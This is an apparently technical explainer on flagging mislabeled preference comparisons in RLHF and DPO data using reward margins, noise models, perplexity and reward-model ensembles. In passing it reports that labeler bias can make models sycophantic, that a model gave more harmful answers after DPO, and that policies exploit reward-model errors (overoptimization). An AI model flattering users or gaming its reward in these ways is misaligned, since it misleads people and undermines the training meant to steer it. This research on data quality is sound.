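# Flagging mislabeled preference comparisons from reward margins and training dynamics

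## Comparison pairs, reward models and the ways a label can be wrong

A raw language model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by training it on comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. Over many thousands of these records, the model shifts toward the kind of answer people tend to prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, uses the same records without reinforcement learning.

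Some of the records have wrong labels. A worker may hit the wrong key, pick an answer despite having no opinion, or believe a confident answer that is false. The datasets are too large for anyone to reread, so researchers look for automatic ways to find the records that may be wrong. Most of these methods train a model on the data and then look for records it fits badly. A rule that marks such records as suspect is called a flag. How useful a flag is depends on what one means by a wrong label.

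### Where the comparisons come from

The basic record is a comparison pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response somebody preferred. The preferred response is called *chosen* and the other is called *rejected*.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparison pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* reply, so anyone training a harmless assistant on that data has to reverse the labels. The interface recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences, kept no ties, and weighted the rest equally.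 The researchers did not expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred replies with web links that led nowhere.

OpenAI collected comparisons differently for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 36 pairs for nine responses. This saves labor, but one badly misplaced response can mislabel up to eight pairs, so the errors in the dataset are not independent.

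In many current projects, a second language model judges the responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese model family, sampled four responses per prompt, had gpt-oss-120b score them, and took the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. It discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the judge's scores would not teach the model to prefer a particular length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also used a judging model and no human labels, but it required the chosen answer to be the longer of the two. As a result, the chosen answer is longer in all of the roughly 12,000 pairs for the smaller of its two models.

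### From labels to scores

A reward model is a model trained on comparison pairs to give any single response a score. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, m. It is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(m) over all pairs. Some values:

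| Reward margin | Probability of the recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it, so a response's score means little unless it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

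The Bradley-Terry formula also predicts how often people will pick the lower-scoring response, even if no one makes a mistake. If the true margin is 1, they will do so 27% of the time. These predictions hold up fairly well. Bai and colleagues measured how often their reward models agreed with crowdworkers at each size of score gap. For models trained only on helpfulness data, agreement was close to the predicted curve. Models trained on the mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly underconfident.

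DPO has no separate reward model, but it has a margin all the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF goal, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a frozen reference model. The best possible model under that goal gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled, where β sets how costly drift is. Solving for the reward gives

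r = β log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

with π the probability of the response under the model in training and π_ref its probability under the reference. The prompt term cancels as soon as one subtracts two rewards, which leaves

m = β [log(π / π_ref) for the chosen response − log(π / π_ref) for the rejected one]

DPO uses this m in the same loss. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5. The margin is then 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.5, and the implied probability of the label is 82%. Training normally begins with π as a copy of the reference, so every margin starts at zero and carries no information until the model has learned from the other pairs.

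Rafailov and colleagues also derived each pair's weight in the gradient. It is proportional to σ(−m), so it is largest for pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but a pair with a reversed label pushes the model unusually strongly in the wrong direction, at least until the model has fitted it.

### Four things that can be wrong with a label

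A *flipped label* is the opposite of the one the annotator, or the labeling rule, intended. For example, a worker compares two responses to the prompt "What is 15% of 80?" One gives 12, with a line of working, and the other gives 15. The worker means to pick the first but hits the wrong key. A correct label exists, and the worker would supply it if asked again.

A worker who has to choose between the responses "Ash" and "Smoke" to the prompt "Suggest a name for a grey cat" might choose "Ash" one day but might well have chosen "Smoke" the next. The pair is *ambiguous*, and the only correct label is "tie," which many datasets don't allow. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the survey-research term "non-attitude" for the extreme case, in which someone gives an answer without holding any opinion. They propose to detect non-attitudes by asking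 the same person about the same item twice.

*Annotator disagreement* looks similar in the data, but it comes from stable differences in what people prefer. Suppose the prompt is "How do I poach an egg?" and one response is two sentences long, while the other is twelve numbered steps with reasons. A practiced cook prefers the short one, a beginner prefers the long one, and both would choose the same way next week. Each person's label is correct for them, but the pair has no single correct label. The most accurate single record would be a proportion, say 60% for the short answer. In datasets with one label per pair, this disagreement is invisible because the cook's label looks just like one that everybody would endorse.

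The last case is *systematic bias*. A user writes, "I've read that you can see the Great Wall from the Moon. How long did it take to build?" Both responses answer the question, but one goes along with the claim about the Moon and the other says it is false. The worker picks the agreeable one. Seen alone, this could be a flipped label. It counts as bias because workers make the same choice whenever the more agreeable response is the less accurate one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this case formally and show when labelers who favor agreement produce a reward that favors it too.

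A biased label can be corrected if the standard is factual accuracy. If the standard is which response the person preferred, the label is already correct, and a reward model that reproduces it is doing what it was trained to do. Style biases are even harder to classify. In the CantoneseLLM data, every individual label could be correct, because the bias toward length is visible only across many pairs.

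Flips can also become bias. If a data-processing script failed to reverse the picks in Anthropic's "more harmful" task, every label in that part of the data would be backwards. Whether a flag catches an error depends on whether the rest of the data contradicts it or repeats it.

Most formal definitions in this literature cover only some of these cases. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, treats a label as mistaken when the rejected response is "genuinely preferable," which assumes there is a fact about which response in each pair is better. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows a label to be clean, flipped or a tie, and uses the DPO margin to decide how much weight to give each state for each pair. The tie state covers the cat names, but the egg and the Great Wall have no separate states. The tie state also includes pairs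 for which the current margin offers too little evidence, so it combines a property of the pair with a property of a partly trained model.

### Two formulas for random error

Theorists need something simpler than four kinds of defect, so they generally use one of two noise models. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* by Im and Li (2025) gives convenient definitions of both.

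In the *ε-mislabeled* model, someone takes a clean dataset and flips each label with probability ε, regardless of what the pair contains. In the *ω-uncertain* model, the label depends on how far apart the two responses really are:

P(the better response gets the label "chosen") = σ(true reward gap / ω)

The labels are nearly always right when ω is very small and essentially random when it is very large. Setting ω to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model.

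The two models differ in which pairs get wrong labels. Let ε be 10% and ω be 1. For a pair with a true gap of 3, where one response is clearly better, the label is wrong 10% of the time under the ε model and about 5% of the time under the ω model. For a pair with a gap of 0.2, the error rate is still 10% under the ε model but rises to 45% under the ω model. So ε noise puts many wrong labels on easy pairs, where a decent reward model will show a large margin against the label. Errors from ω noise are concentrated on close calls, where the margin is near zero whichever way the label points. Flags should therefore work much better against ε noise.

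Real data seem closer to the ω kind. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes preference noise as dependent on the pair, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. It also reports noise in public datasets, whatever the source of the labels. However, its noise rates seem to be based on counts of flagged pairs, so flagging errors affect those rates.

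Im and Li also prove a result that helps explain why flags can work. If the two kinds of example are well separated and there are enough of them, the trained model's error rate on new pairs stays near zero as ε rises, and the noise it can tolerate approaches one half as the dataset grows. The proof covers only a limited stretch of training and assumes a particular geometry for the model's internal representations, but the intuition is sound. Scattered flips mostly cancel out, so the model still learns the general pattern, which the flipped labels then contradict.

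Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that labelers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about annotators who work under stress. More labels average out the effect of stress if it shifts each person's choices in a random direction, but if it shifts most people's choices the same way, more labels only reinforce the shifted preference in the reward model. They hypothesize this effect of stress and do not measure it, but the statistical argument applies to any tendency that labelers share. Neither the ε model nor the ω model includes such a tendency.

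### What the agreement rates showed

Two numbers from 2022 did a lot to make label noise a research topic. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, set out to find bad labels with reward models, they cited both figures as evidence that the data contained incorrect and ambiguous pairs. (They went on to find negative average margins on about a quarter of Anthropic's pairs.)

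The agreement rates look less alarming in the original papers. Ouyang and colleagues called the agreement among their labelers "quite high," and a second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues called their own figure poor, but it comes from only about 320 examples. They suspected these examples were unrepresentative because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

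A more basic problem with reading an agreement rate as an error rate is that datasets with very different error rates can have the same agreement rate. Two people choosing at random agree half the time, so the scale effectively starts at 50%. Suppose every pair has a clearly better response and each labeler independently misses it with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². This equals 72.6% when e, the share of wrong labels, is about 16%. Now suppose that no labels are wrong, but 55% of the pairs are toss-ups on which each person picks at random. The labelers agree on all of the other 45% and on half of the toss-ups, which again comes to about 73%.

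Close calls seem to account for much of the disagreement between labelers. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers labeled pairs of summaries themselves and agreed with one another 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. In an annotation test reported in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups judged 209 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. Differences in taste also matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement in two datasets to individual preference rather than mistakes.

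Some disagreement probably comes from errors. The OpenAI researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other, probably because discussion revealed something one of them had missed, or because one of them gave way. But dropping suspect labels mostly hurt. Labels that workers had given with low confidence still improved the reward model, and leaving out the workers with the poorest agreement did not help.

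High agreement among labelers doesn't guarantee a correct label either. If every labeler prefers the response that supports the user's false claim about the Great Wall, agreement on that pair is 100%, but the label is still wrong.

### Hard to fit, or harmful

Flagging by margin or loss finds pairs with labels to which a model trained on similar data assigns low probability. This works well for an isolated flipped label on an easy pair, but it misses labels that follow a dataset-wide bias, because the model has learned the bias and assigns those labels high probability.

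Developers often care less about whether labels are wrong than about what models learn from the data. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, on harmful requests that included a distracting addition. The model gave harmful answers much more often after DPO than before it. According to Ai2, researchers could identify individual training examples associated with the change because the institute publishes its chosen and rejected responses. Those pairs may have flipped labels, may be ones on which people sincerely disagree, or may look ordinary but share a tendency that no single label would reveal. The pairs that are hardest for a model to fit are not necessarily the ones that cause the harm, and experiments are needed to measure how much the two groups overlap.

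## The reward margin and what a negative one shows

The most direct way to flag mislabeled pairs is to sort them by reward margin. Researchers train a reward model, score both responses in every pair, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, and mark the pairs with the lowest margins as suspect.

Suppose a worker means to choose 12 as the answer to "What is 15% of 80?" but hits the wrong key, so the dataset records 15 as the chosen response. If the reward model scores 12 at 1.9 and 15 at −0.8, the margin is −0.8 − 1.9 = −2.7. If that margin ranks the pair 6,000th from the bottom in a dataset of 100,000, flagging the lowest 20% catches it.

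The cutoff is a judgment call. Flagging the 20% of pairs with the lowest margins marks that many even if every label is right. If every negative margin is flagged instead, the number of flags depends on the model. A reward model's accuracy on a set of pairs is the share with positive margins, so the share flagged is one minus the accuracy. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, compared models of different accuracy on Anthropic's comparison data. A model with 410 million parameters had an accuracy of 59% on the test labels, and one with 13 billion had 72%. Flagging negative margins would therefore mark 41% of the same labeled test pairs with the smaller model and 28% with the larger one.

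*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) notes that the sign of the margin shows only whether the model and the label agree, while the size also shows how strongly they agree or disagree. Margins of −0.1 and −6 are both disagreements, but the first could easily change sign if someone retrained the model.

### Where the score comes from

Scoring the pairs with a model trained on those same pairs takes the fewest resources. This can work because scattered label swaps do little to change the overall pattern the model learns. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs in Anthropic's data and trained two reward models on them. The smaller of the two stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. However, the average margin shrank steadily as the share of swaps grew, so a cutoff such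 as −2 means different things in a clean dataset and a noisy one.

A reward model that has memorized a flipped label gives the pair a positive margin, so a check for negative margins misses it. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model for more than one pass over the data, its accuracy on the training pairs kept rising while its accuracy on other pairs stalled or fell. Stopping after one pass limits memorization, but training on each pair has still pushed its margin toward its label.

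Held-out folds avoid this. The researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and rotates until every pair has a score from a model that wasn't trained on its label. This requires five training runs. In data like OpenAI's, where one ranking yields many pairs, all pairs from the same prompt should go into the same fold. Otherwise, if a response was ranked wrongly, a model trained on some of its pairs can repeat the error when scoring the others.

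A held-out model still learns whatever the folds have in common. If a script failed to reverse the picks in Anthropic's "more harmful" task, every fold would contain the same backwards labels and the margins would look normal. An outside reward model, trained on other data, would give negative margins to many of those comparisons, but it can only reveal biases that it doesn't share with the dataset.

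An outside model also makes its own errors. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model's scores for correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily, and it scored a fair number of correct solutions below incorrect ones to the same problem. In a pair of two such solutions, the label is certainly right but the margin is negative. The researchers kept only pairs in which the correct solution won by at least 2 points. This suited their experiment, but using the same filter to clean a dataset would remove correct labels wherever the model is bad at arithmetic.

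The sources do overlap. Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO's estimates of which labels are flipped with the preferences of an independent reward model. About 78% of the time, a randomly chosen pair on which that model disagrees with the label has a higher flip estimate than a randomly chosen pair on which it agrees. That is well above chance, but different scorers would still flag noticeably different sets of pairs.

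### From a margin to a probability

How likely is it that a label with a margin of −2 is flipped? Let e be the flip rate, the share of labels that are flipped. Assume for now that the reward model is right, so that σ(m) is the probability that an annotator really prefers the response recorded as chosen. There are two ways to get the recorded label. Either the annotator preferred that response and the record kept the choice, which has probability (1 − e)σ(m), or the annotator preferred the other response and the record reversed it, which has probability eσ(−m). The probability of a flip is the second as a share of the total:

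P(flipped | m) = eσ(−m) / [(1 − e)σ(m) + eσ(−m)]

It is easier to see what this does in terms of odds. Since σ(−m)/σ(m) equals exp(−m),

odds of a flip = e/(1 − e) × exp(−m)

With a flip rate of 10%, the prior odds that a label is flipped are 1 to 9. A margin of −2 multiplies these odds by 7.4, giving odds of 0.82, or a probability of about 45%. A margin of −5.86 multiplies the prior odds by about 350, giving a probability of about 97%.

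| Reward margin | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| −1 | 13% | 23% | 48% |
| −2 | 28% | 45% | 71% |
| −4 | 74% | 86% | 95% |
| −5.86 | 95% | 97% | 99% |

At a flip rate of 10%, more than half of the labels with a margin of −2 are what the annotator intended. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick a response that scores 2 points lower about 12% of the time, and because 90% of labels are unflipped, these choices outnumber the flips. A flip is the more likely explanation only when the margin is below about −2.2.

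*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to weight pairs during training. Each pair's weight is the probability that its label is correct, which is one minus the formula above. The method also gives each annotator a separate reliability and updates it to the average weight of that annotator's labels. A margin of −2 implies a 28% chance of a flip if the annotator reverses 5% of labels, but 76% if the annotator reverses 30%. Early in training, when the model gives every preference a probability near one half, the weight for every pair is about equal to its annotator's reliability.

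### What the calculation assumes

The big assumption is that the reward model is right. The formula has no term for a mistaken model, so it attributes every disagreement to chance or a wrong label. If there is a 5% chance that the model has ranked the two responses backwards with the same confidence, the probability of a flipped label at a margin of −5.86 drops from 97% to 67%. Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each annotator's true reliability, but the proof requires a model whose probabilities match people's real preferences exactly.

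The formula also uses one flip rate for all pairs, like the ε-mislabeled model, although real errors probably cluster on close calls. The simulations in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) include this kind of noise. If real errors do cluster this way, the flip rate to use at −5.86 is the rate among pairs with one obviously better response. An extreme margin is therefore strong evidence of a flip only if people or scripts sometimes mislabel these easy pairs. With a flip rate of 1%, the formula gives a 78% chance of a flip, and with 0.1% it gives 26%.

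The formula also needs margins that predict what annotators prefer, but a model trained on noisy data learns to predict the labels, errors included, which compresses the scale of its margins. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, even the best response is labeled "chosen" at most 90% of the time, so a well-calibrated model trained on those labels should only produce margins between −2.2 and 2.2. A margin of −2 from that model implies about an 82% chance of a flip, instead of the 45% the formula gives. Real reward models produce margins well beyond this limit, so they are overconfident, or flips are rarer than 10% on easy pairs, or both.

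*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), a materials-science paper with the same statistical problem, estimates the scale of the margins and the flip rate together. It fits the reward on four folds of comparisons, freezes it, and then finds the margin rescaling and flip rate that best explain the labels on held-out comparisons. It reports that using the training comparisons for this last step gives too low a flip rate, as one would expect if the model has already fitted some of the flips.

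The labels determine the flip rate e only if we assume it is below one half, because reversing every score and replacing e with 1 − e leaves the probability of every recorded label unchanged. Judging by the labels alone, a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped looks the same as one with 90% flipped and the opposite true preferences. Every margin flag that learns from the suspect data therefore assumes that most of the labels are correct.

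Assuming a positive flip rate also reduces accuracy when few comparisons are flipped. In the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the relative error of the estimated preferences was 0.25 for PLC-DPO and 0.72 for a method that trims a share of the comparisons, both of which make this assumption.

### Ten reward models on Anthropic's data

Wang and colleagues did the experiment that made margin flags popular, in January 2024. They took about 170,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a dataset known as HH-RLHF, and set aside 10% for validation. On the rest they trained ten reward models, all built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with the data in a different random order each time. They then averaged the ten margins for each pair. (The spread of the ten margins is a separate signal.)

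About a quarter of the pairs have a negative average margin. This mostly restates that the ten models together agreed with about 75% of the labels, which is not the same as saying that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, true score gaps of about 1.1 would produce the same share even if no labels had been flipped.

The comparison with GPT-4's labels is better evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on, and sorted the pairs by average margin into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero, and 95.6% in the highest group.

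That lowest group is only about 3% of the validation set, so the 16.4% figure does not apply to every pair with a negative margin. Pairs just below zero presumably look much more like the 54.4% group. GPT-4's judgments can also be biased. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (93%). But if GPT-4 and the reward model both favor long, thorough answers, they will agree whether or not the label is wrong.

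The paper's example of an incorrect label has an average margin of −5.86. The prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is only "That's a tough one," while the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. Few people are likely to sincerely prefer the chosen response.

Next, the researchers split the training data into ten equal parts by average margin and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest parts did worse than chance on the validation set. The next two parts, with margins around zero, gave models that were right about half the time. The remaining parts gave useful models. When the researchers reversed all the labels in the lowest 20%, those pairs became about as good for training as normal data.

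They took this as confirmation that the lowest 20% are mostly incorrect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the selection partly guarantees the result. If no labels were flipped and people's choices just varied in the ordinary way, the pairs with the lowest margins would be the ones where someone went against the majority pattern. A model trained only on those pairs would learn the reverse of the pattern and fail on validation data that follows it, and reversing the labels would fix the problem. The same would happen if the lowest 20% came from a minority with consistent but unusual tastes. The experiment does establish that the low-margin labels consistently oppose the rest of the data.

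Training on the full dataset is closer to what a developer would do. In that setting, the ordinary reward model's validation accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, while reversing the lowest-margin labels kept accuracy stable. The ordinary model reached a higher peak on the original validation labels but not on the labels GPT-4 had cleaned, which suggests that some of its advantage came from fitting noise.

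Later in 2024, in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare two assistants trained with these reward models. One was an ordinary RLHF assistant, and the other used a reward model trained with low-margin labels reversed. On 100 harmful prompts, the assistant trained with reversed labels won 66 comparisons and lost 10. On 100 ordinary requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20. The researchers suggest that the noise is concentrated in the harmlessness data. Another possibility is that HH-RLHF combines two conflicting labeling rules, since the helpfulness workers rewarded compliance and the harmlessness labels favor refusal. The researchers also mention a possible conflict between the two aims. A label that is correct under one rule can have a negative margin because the labels on similar prompts mostly follow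 the other. Reversing it would then make the data more consistent without correcting an error.

Reversing a label is an all-or-nothing correction, so they also tried a graded one, replacing each label with a target probability, σ(average margin). A pair with an average margin of −2 gets a target of 12% for its recorded label, which is nearly a reversal, while a pair with an average margin near zero gets about 50%. This version won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on harmful prompts, and won 24 and lost 16 on ordinary requests.

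Models trained only on the 10% of pairs with the largest margins were not the most accurate. Their training loss fell quickly to nearly zero while the validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues concluded that these models were learning surface patterns. One of the strongest pairs, with a margin of 9.16, suggests how this could happen. The prompt asks for a singer's home address, the chosen response opens with "No" and the rejected one opens with "Yes." A model can get pairs like this right from a cue as simple as the opening word. Once it does, the loss is so small that further training on the pair does little to teach the model why the refusal is better. Softened labels helped, probably because they keep the loss from reaching zero. With a target of 90%, for example, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so a model is penalized if it relies on one cue to push the margin much higher.

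All of this comes from models of one size, and the researchers had no human-verified clean labels to check against, a limitation they acknowledge.

### Margins near zero

Unlike a negative margin, a margin of exactly zero leaves the formula's probability of a flip at e, so the model has added no information. When the margin is near zero, there is often nothing to correct. In Wang and colleagues' example, the user asks for help setting up a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average margin is 0.0027, and reversing the label would make the data neither better nor worse.

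But a small margin can also mean that the model has learned too little to tell two very different responses apart, and PLC-DPO's tie category does not separate the two cases. Because margins grow during DPO training, Cho and colleagues assign pairs to this category after subtracting a running average from each margin and dividing by a running standard deviation. If the average margin is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, a margin of 0.5 therefore counts as evidence against a pair's label, even though the model ranks the two responses the same way as the label. The evidence for a tie is strongest at a margin of 1.5. Cho and colleagues note that the resulting weights are not calibrated probabilities.

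The tie category helps when the data contains many real ties. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by language models, with pairs whose two responses had equal ratings. As the share of ties added this way increased from zero to 30%, PLC-DPO's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the same data rose from about 58% to 68.5%. RE-PO, which treats every label as either correct or flipped, won 51.6% of the time at the 30% level. The tie category mattered less on the original dataset, where removing it lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip category lowered it to 51.6%.

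Many developers delete pairs with small margins. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes data. The paper's margin is the gap between the ratings that language models gave the two responses when the dataset was built. The higher-rated response is always the chosen one, so this margin is never negative and cannot reveal a flipped label. It does identify close calls, and about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap below 1.

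They first confirmed that models trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs with large gaps did better than models trained on 5,000 pairs with small gaps. One likely reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are nearly the same. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only on the pairs with larger gaps, from easiest to hardest. For the 7,387 closest pairs, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response without using the rejected one.

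With Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, from 9.4% to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the score was lower than with DPO, 16.6% against 20.4%. Widening the cutoff for a close call to cover about half the data reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score to 3.8%, almost what the model had scored before any preference training.

The close pairs could produce this gain even if their labels were unreliable, because supervised fine-tuning uses only the text of the chosen response, not the comparison. If both responses are good, either is a decent example to imitate. A near-zero margin may therefore be a reason to stop using a pair as a comparison but keep its chosen response as an example for fine-tuning.

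### Perplexity in place of a reward

A flag doesn't need a reward model. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, use a language model's perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so predictable text has low perplexity. Their method, PerpCorrect, computes

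PPLDiff = log perplexity of the chosen response − log perplexity of the rejected response

with the prompt included in both texts. A model that has learned people's preferences should find good responses more predictable, so a high PPLDiff is a sign of a flip, the opposite direction from a reward margin. If the chosen response has a perplexity of 12 and the rejected one 8, PPLDiff is about 0.41, which counts against the label.

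PPLDiff is similar to the DPO margin, with two differences. It averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up, so a response doesn't get a larger value just because it is long. It also doesn't subtract a reference model's log-probabilities, so it also reflects how ordinary the wording is, regardless of the answer's quality. In a model without preference training, it reflects little else. Kong and colleagues found that PPLDiff values from such a model formed a single bell curve around zero, with flipped and clean pairs thoroughly mixed.

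To separate clean pairs from flipped ones, PerpCorrect needs a small set of pairs with verified labels. It first trains a surrogate model on these with DPO, which shifts the clean pairs toward negative values and the flipped pairs toward positive values, though the two groups still overlap a lot. It then fits two bell curves to the values, adds the pairs at both extremes to the training set with the labels at the flipped end reversed, and retrains the surrogate. After several rounds, the curves are well separated. PerpCorrect then reverses every label on the flipped side of the point where they cross and trains the final model on the corrected data.

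Kong and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random. With 40% of the labels flipped in the Golden HH dataset, Llama 2 7B trained with ordinary DPO reached 53% accuracy on test preferences, barely above chance. PerpCorrect reached 95%, but a competing method that adjusts the DPO loss for a known flip rate reached 90%. With 10% flipped, ordinary DPO reached 92.5% and PerpCorrect 97.5%. On OASST1, a harder collection of conversations, PerpCorrect raised a smaller model's accuracy from 52% to 68% with 40% flipped.

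PerpCorrect relies heavily on its verified pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped, ten verified pairs gave 81% accuracy, thirty gave 94%, and two hundred gave 96%. The pairs also provide outside information about which direction is correct, which a reward model trained only on the suspect data lacks. However, if the verified labels share the annotators' bias, the surrogate starts with that bias.

Testing on random flips favors PerpCorrect, because many of the flips land on easy pairs. PerpCorrect also uses two mirror-image bell curves with no third curve for ties, so it has to put a pair like the two running questions on one side or the other. The repeated rounds take a lot of compute, since each one rescores the whole dataset and retrains a surrogate as large as the final model.

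## Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models

A single reward model gives each pair one margin, which may differ from the margin a similarly trained model would give. Researchers can check this by training several models, called an ensemble, and scoring every pair with all of them. They can then compute three figures for each pair: the mean of the margins, their standard deviation, and a vote, which is the number of models that score the rejected response higher.

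### Mean, spread and vote

Two pairs can have the same mean for very different reasons. Suppose five models give these margins:

| Margins | Mean | Spread | Votes against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.06 | 5 of 5 |
| −4.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 1 of 5 |

In the first pair, every model scores the response labeled as preferred slightly below the other. In the second, four models score it higher, but the fifth scores it so much lower that the mean margin is negative.

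Most research on reward-model ensembles aims to stop a language model from exploiting the errors of a single reward model, and averaging the scores has the same weakness there. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on data with 25% of the labels flipped, then used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. When they picked by mean score, quality eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, because one model that overrates a bad response can raise the mean. Quality did not fall when they picked by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a penalty for variance among the scores.

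The spread should be calculated from margins, because two models can give identical margins even when their raw scores differ by an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed raw scores in *Helping or Herding?*, so they added a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward-model uncertainty, puts an interval around each response's score and counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Its ranking penalizes methods for confident predictions that contradict the label, which makes sense on a benchmark with trusted labels. In a dataset with flipped labels, those predictions would be the best candidates to flag.

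### How the members come to differ

The simplest way to get different models is to change only the random seed. This changes the order of the training data and usually the starting weights of the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score. Coste and colleagues built their ensembles this way, and Yeh and Li used eight models with different seeds to calculate average margins for their benchmark.

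Models that differ only in their seeds start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels, so they share many of their errors. Each model's margin can be written as

margin = true margin + shared error + individual error

Averaging the margins of ten models reduces their individual errors but not the error they share, and the spread of the margins measures only the individual errors. If the true margin is 2, the shared error is −3 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ten margins will cluster around −1, and a correct label will look quite clearly wrong.

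Another option is to vary the training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 in each model, with equal probability, so about half of the models never learn from a given label. This helps in finding bad labels because those models provide margins that the pair's own label hasn't influenced, much like held-out folds. But each model trains on only about half the data. Coste and colleagues trained every model on all of the data because smaller training sets gave worse reward models.

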